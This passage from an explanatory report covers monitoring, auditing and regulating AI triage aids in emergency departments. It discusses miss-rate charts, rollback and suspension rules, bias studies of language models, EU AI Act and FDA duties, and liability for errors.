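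Because the number of critical patients varies from week to week, a hospital may prefer to update the total after each patient. Each missed patient adds ln(0.25 ÷ 0.17), or about 0.39, and each one caught subtracts ln(0.83 ÷ 0.75), or about 0.10. Even then, a department with ten critical patients a week would need around three months to detect the change.

Small departments should therefore watch missing inputs closely, because every visit can be used to measure how often they occur. If a department has 1,050 visits a week and oxygen saturation is usually missing in 2%, the upper limit is about 3.3%. A rise to 5% would almost certainly exceed it in the first week. Some models tolerate missing data better than others. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested language models and conventional machine learning on emergency triage and found the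 language models more robust to missing data.

Reading the records of missed patients can reveal a problem sooner than any monitoring chart. Ten records a week at 15 minutes each take two and a half hours. Suppose the aid misreads the complaint in one of every 20 missed cases, so reviewers normally see one such case every two weeks. Four in a single week would happen by chance only about once in 11 years. But reviewers look for many patterns at once, and if they watch for 20 equally common causes, a cluster of this size will turn up by chance about every seven months. Such a cluster is a good reason to check the software that day, but it doesn't prove that the software is at fault.

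The chart can also trigger an alarm when triage has improved. Suppose nurses miss 10 of 60 critical patients, and prompt treatment then starts keeping 20 of the other 50 out of intensive care. Nurses still miss the same 10, but the share missed rises from 17% to 25% because only 40 patients now count as critical. Plotting the number missed per 1,000 visits alongside the share would show that misses had not increased.

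### When to change a threshold, go back or stop

The hospital should write its responses down before release.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Recommendations based on another patient's data, or every patient at the same level | The senior nurse on shift suspends the aid at once |
| A vital sign suddenly missing for many patients | Staff ignore recommendations that depend on it until the connection works |
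| The cumulative chart passes its limit soon after an update | The hospital returns to the old version while it investigates |
| The chart passes its limit with no recent update | Reviewers read the missed cases within days, and the hospital suspends the aid if its advice is the likely cause |
| Risks are accurate, but more patients are at level 2 than the department can treat promptly | The monthly meeting considers a new threshold and tests it on recent cases |
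| One patient dies after a wrong recommendation | A doctor and a nurse review the case by the next working day, and suspend the aid if the fault could recur |

Changing the threshold is the right response only when the estimates are sound and the trade-off has changed. Lowering it won't help if the software misreads a complaint. A department that changes the threshold after every bad week will mostly be responding to chance, since a group whose underlying miss rate stays at 17% will still have weeks at 10% and weeks at 25%.

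Returning to the old version fixes a problem only if the update caused it. If a monitor has started sending readings in the wrong units, both versions will get the wrong numbers. The developer also has to keep the old version installed and check that it still runs on current data.

Suspending an aid also carries risks. If TriageGO caused the improvement at Yale's departments, switching it off while it was working properly would mean missing two or three more of the 60 critical patients seen each week. Nurses who have relied on it may also be out of practice at triaging without it. These risks are reasons to schedule regular shifts without the aid and to restart it promptly after a suspension. If the software keeps running during the suspension with its output hidden from staff, the hospital can check the repair before anyone acts on the output again.

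### Audits by patient group

An aid can perform well overall but badly for one group of patients. Ashour and colleagues call for calibration checks and equity audits by subgroup before routine use, and hospitals should repeat them afterwards. The obvious audit compares groups on the share of critical patients the aid missed and on how closely its predicted risks matched actual outcomes.

This takes many patients. If a group makes up a tenth of the 60 critical patients a week, about 310 of them arrive in a year, and the margin of error around a 17% miss rate is still four percentage points. Testing ten independent groups at the usual 95% level also gives a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that is due to luck.

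A paired test avoids the problem of having too few patients. The hospital takes an old record, changes one detail, runs both versions through the aid and compares the recommendations. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas published a study of this kind, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026.

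UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study that used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers paired patients who were about equally ill on arrival, with only one in each pair later deteriorating. They then asked three open-source language models which patient to prioritise. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models chose the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and asked again.

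Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports the main figures from 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the choice to the healthier patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Both percentages are the worst results for each detail, not averages. The frequent-visitor description did some harm with every model and at both hospitals.

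Any extra sentence might change some of a model's choices, so the comparison between two wordings is more informative. Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But at least one of the pairs differed in more than tone. The neutral version was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the stigmatising one was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day is in more danger of an overdose or a serious infection than someone stable on treatment. That should raise the patient's priority, so a model that lowers it is making a serious mistake. But the gap between the two versions doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

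Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. Another October 2026 experiment, which also used Beth Israel Deaconess records, found an effect of race. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes how Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang tested 20 teams of language models on records that were identical except for a word such as "Black". The teams rated the Black version as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and there was no difference in the other three. These counts don't show how large the shift was. A shift towards urgency harms other people in the queue, not the patient whose record has the added word.

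A patient's sex can also affect a model's recommendation. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three commercial models the same headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and sex. One model sent 96.7% of young men to an emergency department but only 6.7% of young women. The gap disappeared at age 65. The models tended to settle on a pressure disorder that is more common in young women and then recommend an ordinary appointment, even though a brain tumour was still possible. The study tested a single set of symptoms, repeated 30 times per condition, so it can't show how often the problem would arise among real patients.

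A difference in a paired test isn't always an error, because a pregnancy or an age of 85 should sometimes change a triage level. Jarrett's design is strong because the researchers knew which patient had deteriorated, so they could tell harmful changes from reasonable ones. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a larger test in which nine models produced 1.7 million recommendations for 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models occasionally changed the triage priority on nonclinical grounds.

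Averages can hide changes in patients' triage levels. If a label moves 40 patients up one level and 40 down one, the average level stays the same, but 80 patients have a different wait. Auditors therefore need to count changes in each direction.

The results for wording apply mainly to aids that read notes. TriageGO doesn't read how a nurse describes a patient, though its list of active medical problems could include a psychiatric diagnosis. An aid based on a language model may read everything in the record, so its hospital should test how each new version responds to mentions of frequent visits, psychiatric history and drug use, as well as race and sex. Jarrett's team compared pairs of patients rather than a full waiting room. The effects varied a lot between models, so one aid's results are a poor guide to another's.

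### What European law requires

Point 5(d) of Annex III to the EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the draft isn't binding, but it makes clear that human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

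Predictive triage aids probably can't use the Act's exemption for some systems that only check a decision a person has already made. KATE's alerts might seem to qualify, but the exemption never covers profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health.

#### Supervising staff

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the aid so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Supervisors must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, a term used in the Act.

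Article 26 sets duties for the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer. The hospital must:

- assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the aid performs
- make sure that the data it enters are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them
- suspend the aid and inform the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
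- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the aid's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the aid at work.

The word "authority" matters most for triage. A hospital that disciplines nurses for overriding the aid would struggle to show that it had given them authority, even if it had trained them well. The hospital would also find it harder to justify leaving one nurse alone to supervise the aid and run the queue, because it has a duty to provide support.

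Under a more general training duty that already applies, hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

#### December 2027 or August 2028

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products that are high-risk under the laws in Annex I, which include the medical device rules. An aid that estimates an individual patient's risk and guides care may well fall under both annexes.

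On the plain wording of the article that sets the dates, December 2027 applies to triage devices, and hospitals and developers should plan for it unless the Commission or a court decides otherwise. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* gives August 2028 for medical technologies, which is right for most devices. But the Commission's draft treats the two routes to high-risk status as running at the same time, as Osborne Clarke explain, so a triage device is also high-risk under Annex III. The article makes no exception for systems covered by both routes.

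When a system falls under both the medical device rules and the AI Act, its developer follows the medical device assessment, which also covers the AI Act's requirements.

#### Retrained versions

A developer that substantially modifies a high-risk system needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A developer that expects to retrain its aid every year therefore has good reason to describe the retraining method and tests at that first assessment.

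An aid already on the market when the rules begin to apply doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This could give developers a reason to avoid major updates to an ageing model. It's unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change. Moving a threshold seems unlikely to qualify, while replacing a random forest with a language model almost certainly would.

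A hospital that substantially modifies an aid can legally become its provider and take on the developer's duties. This is a strong reason to send the grades staff give to the developer instead of retraining the model in-house.

The amendment also helps with group audits by allowing developers and hospitals, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. They may do this only if other data won't suffice, and they must protect the data strictly and delete them afterwards. The new provision for hospitals doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

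### What American law requires

How American law treats a triage aid depends first on whether the aid is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from that definition. To be excluded, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this test in guidance revised in January 2026. Software for time-critical decisions is unlikely to pass, because the user has too little time to review the reasons. A developer could argue that choosing between levels 4 and 5 isn't time-critical, but the argument is much weaker for level 2, where the aid is meant to find patients who can't safely wait and the nurse has only a few minutes. An aid that flags such patients is therefore probably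 a device. A line of text listing three vital signs is unlikely to change that, since it doesn't show how the model weighed them.

If the aid is a device, its developer may need a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* can avoid this. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the developer can then make the changes it describes without asking again. The agency's guidance of December 2024 sets out three parts, shown here with an invented example for a triage aid:

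1. The description of changes might allow yearly retraining on newer visits with the same inputs.
2. The protocol would specify how the developer collects data, retrains the model, tests it and releases it. It might require that sensitivity fall by no more than one percentage point overall or in any large patient group.
3. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks of the changes, such as new errors among patients the old version got right.

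This plan would not cover adding nurses' notes as an input or extending an adult aid to children. It also would not cover a hospital's own retraining, because the plan belongs to the developer and includes only the methods that the FDA has reviewed.

The FDA regulates the product rather than how nurses practise, so American federal device law has no close equivalent of Article 26. Hospitals have to appoint a trained supervisor only if state law, a contract or their own policy requires it. When a device may have caused a death or serious injury, the hospital has ten working days to report it to the manufacturer and, for a death, to the FDA as well. A federal civil rights rule issued in 2024 required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

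### Who answers for an error

Suppose an update stops the aid from reading temperatures, and the aid recommends triage level 3 for a woman with sepsis. Her temperature of 39.6°C is on the nurse's screen. The nurse accepts the recommendation, and the woman collapses in the waiting room. The hospital's weekly report had shown the missing temperatures for two weeks, but nobody had acted on it.

The developer could be at fault for the update, the hospital for ignoring its own report, and the nurse for accepting level 3 despite an obvious fever. Neither the AI Act nor FDA authorisation determines who must compensate the patient.

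EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which will make the developer's liability clearer for products released after that date. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. The developer can also be liable for defects in later updates that it controls. A hospital that substantially modifies the software on its own can become liable as a manufacturer. Courts will still use national law to decide whether the hospital or the nurse was negligent.

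In the United States, patients usually sue under state law, either for malpractice by the hospital or its staff or for a defective product. In a malpractice case, the court asks what a reasonably careful nurse would have done. Following the aid is not a complete defence, nor does overriding it prove negligence. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so it will usually pay the damages, but the employer or the licensing board may still investigate the nurse.

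The outcome of a lawsuit may depend on what the hospital recorded. A useful log would include the software version, its input data, the recommendation and reasons displayed, the nurse's first and final triage levels, and any reason she gave for an override. Patients may sue years after the visit, so the six-month retention period in the AI Act is too short. Without the log, the nurse's signature beside the final level may be the only evidence left, even if she chose that level because of a faulty recommendation.
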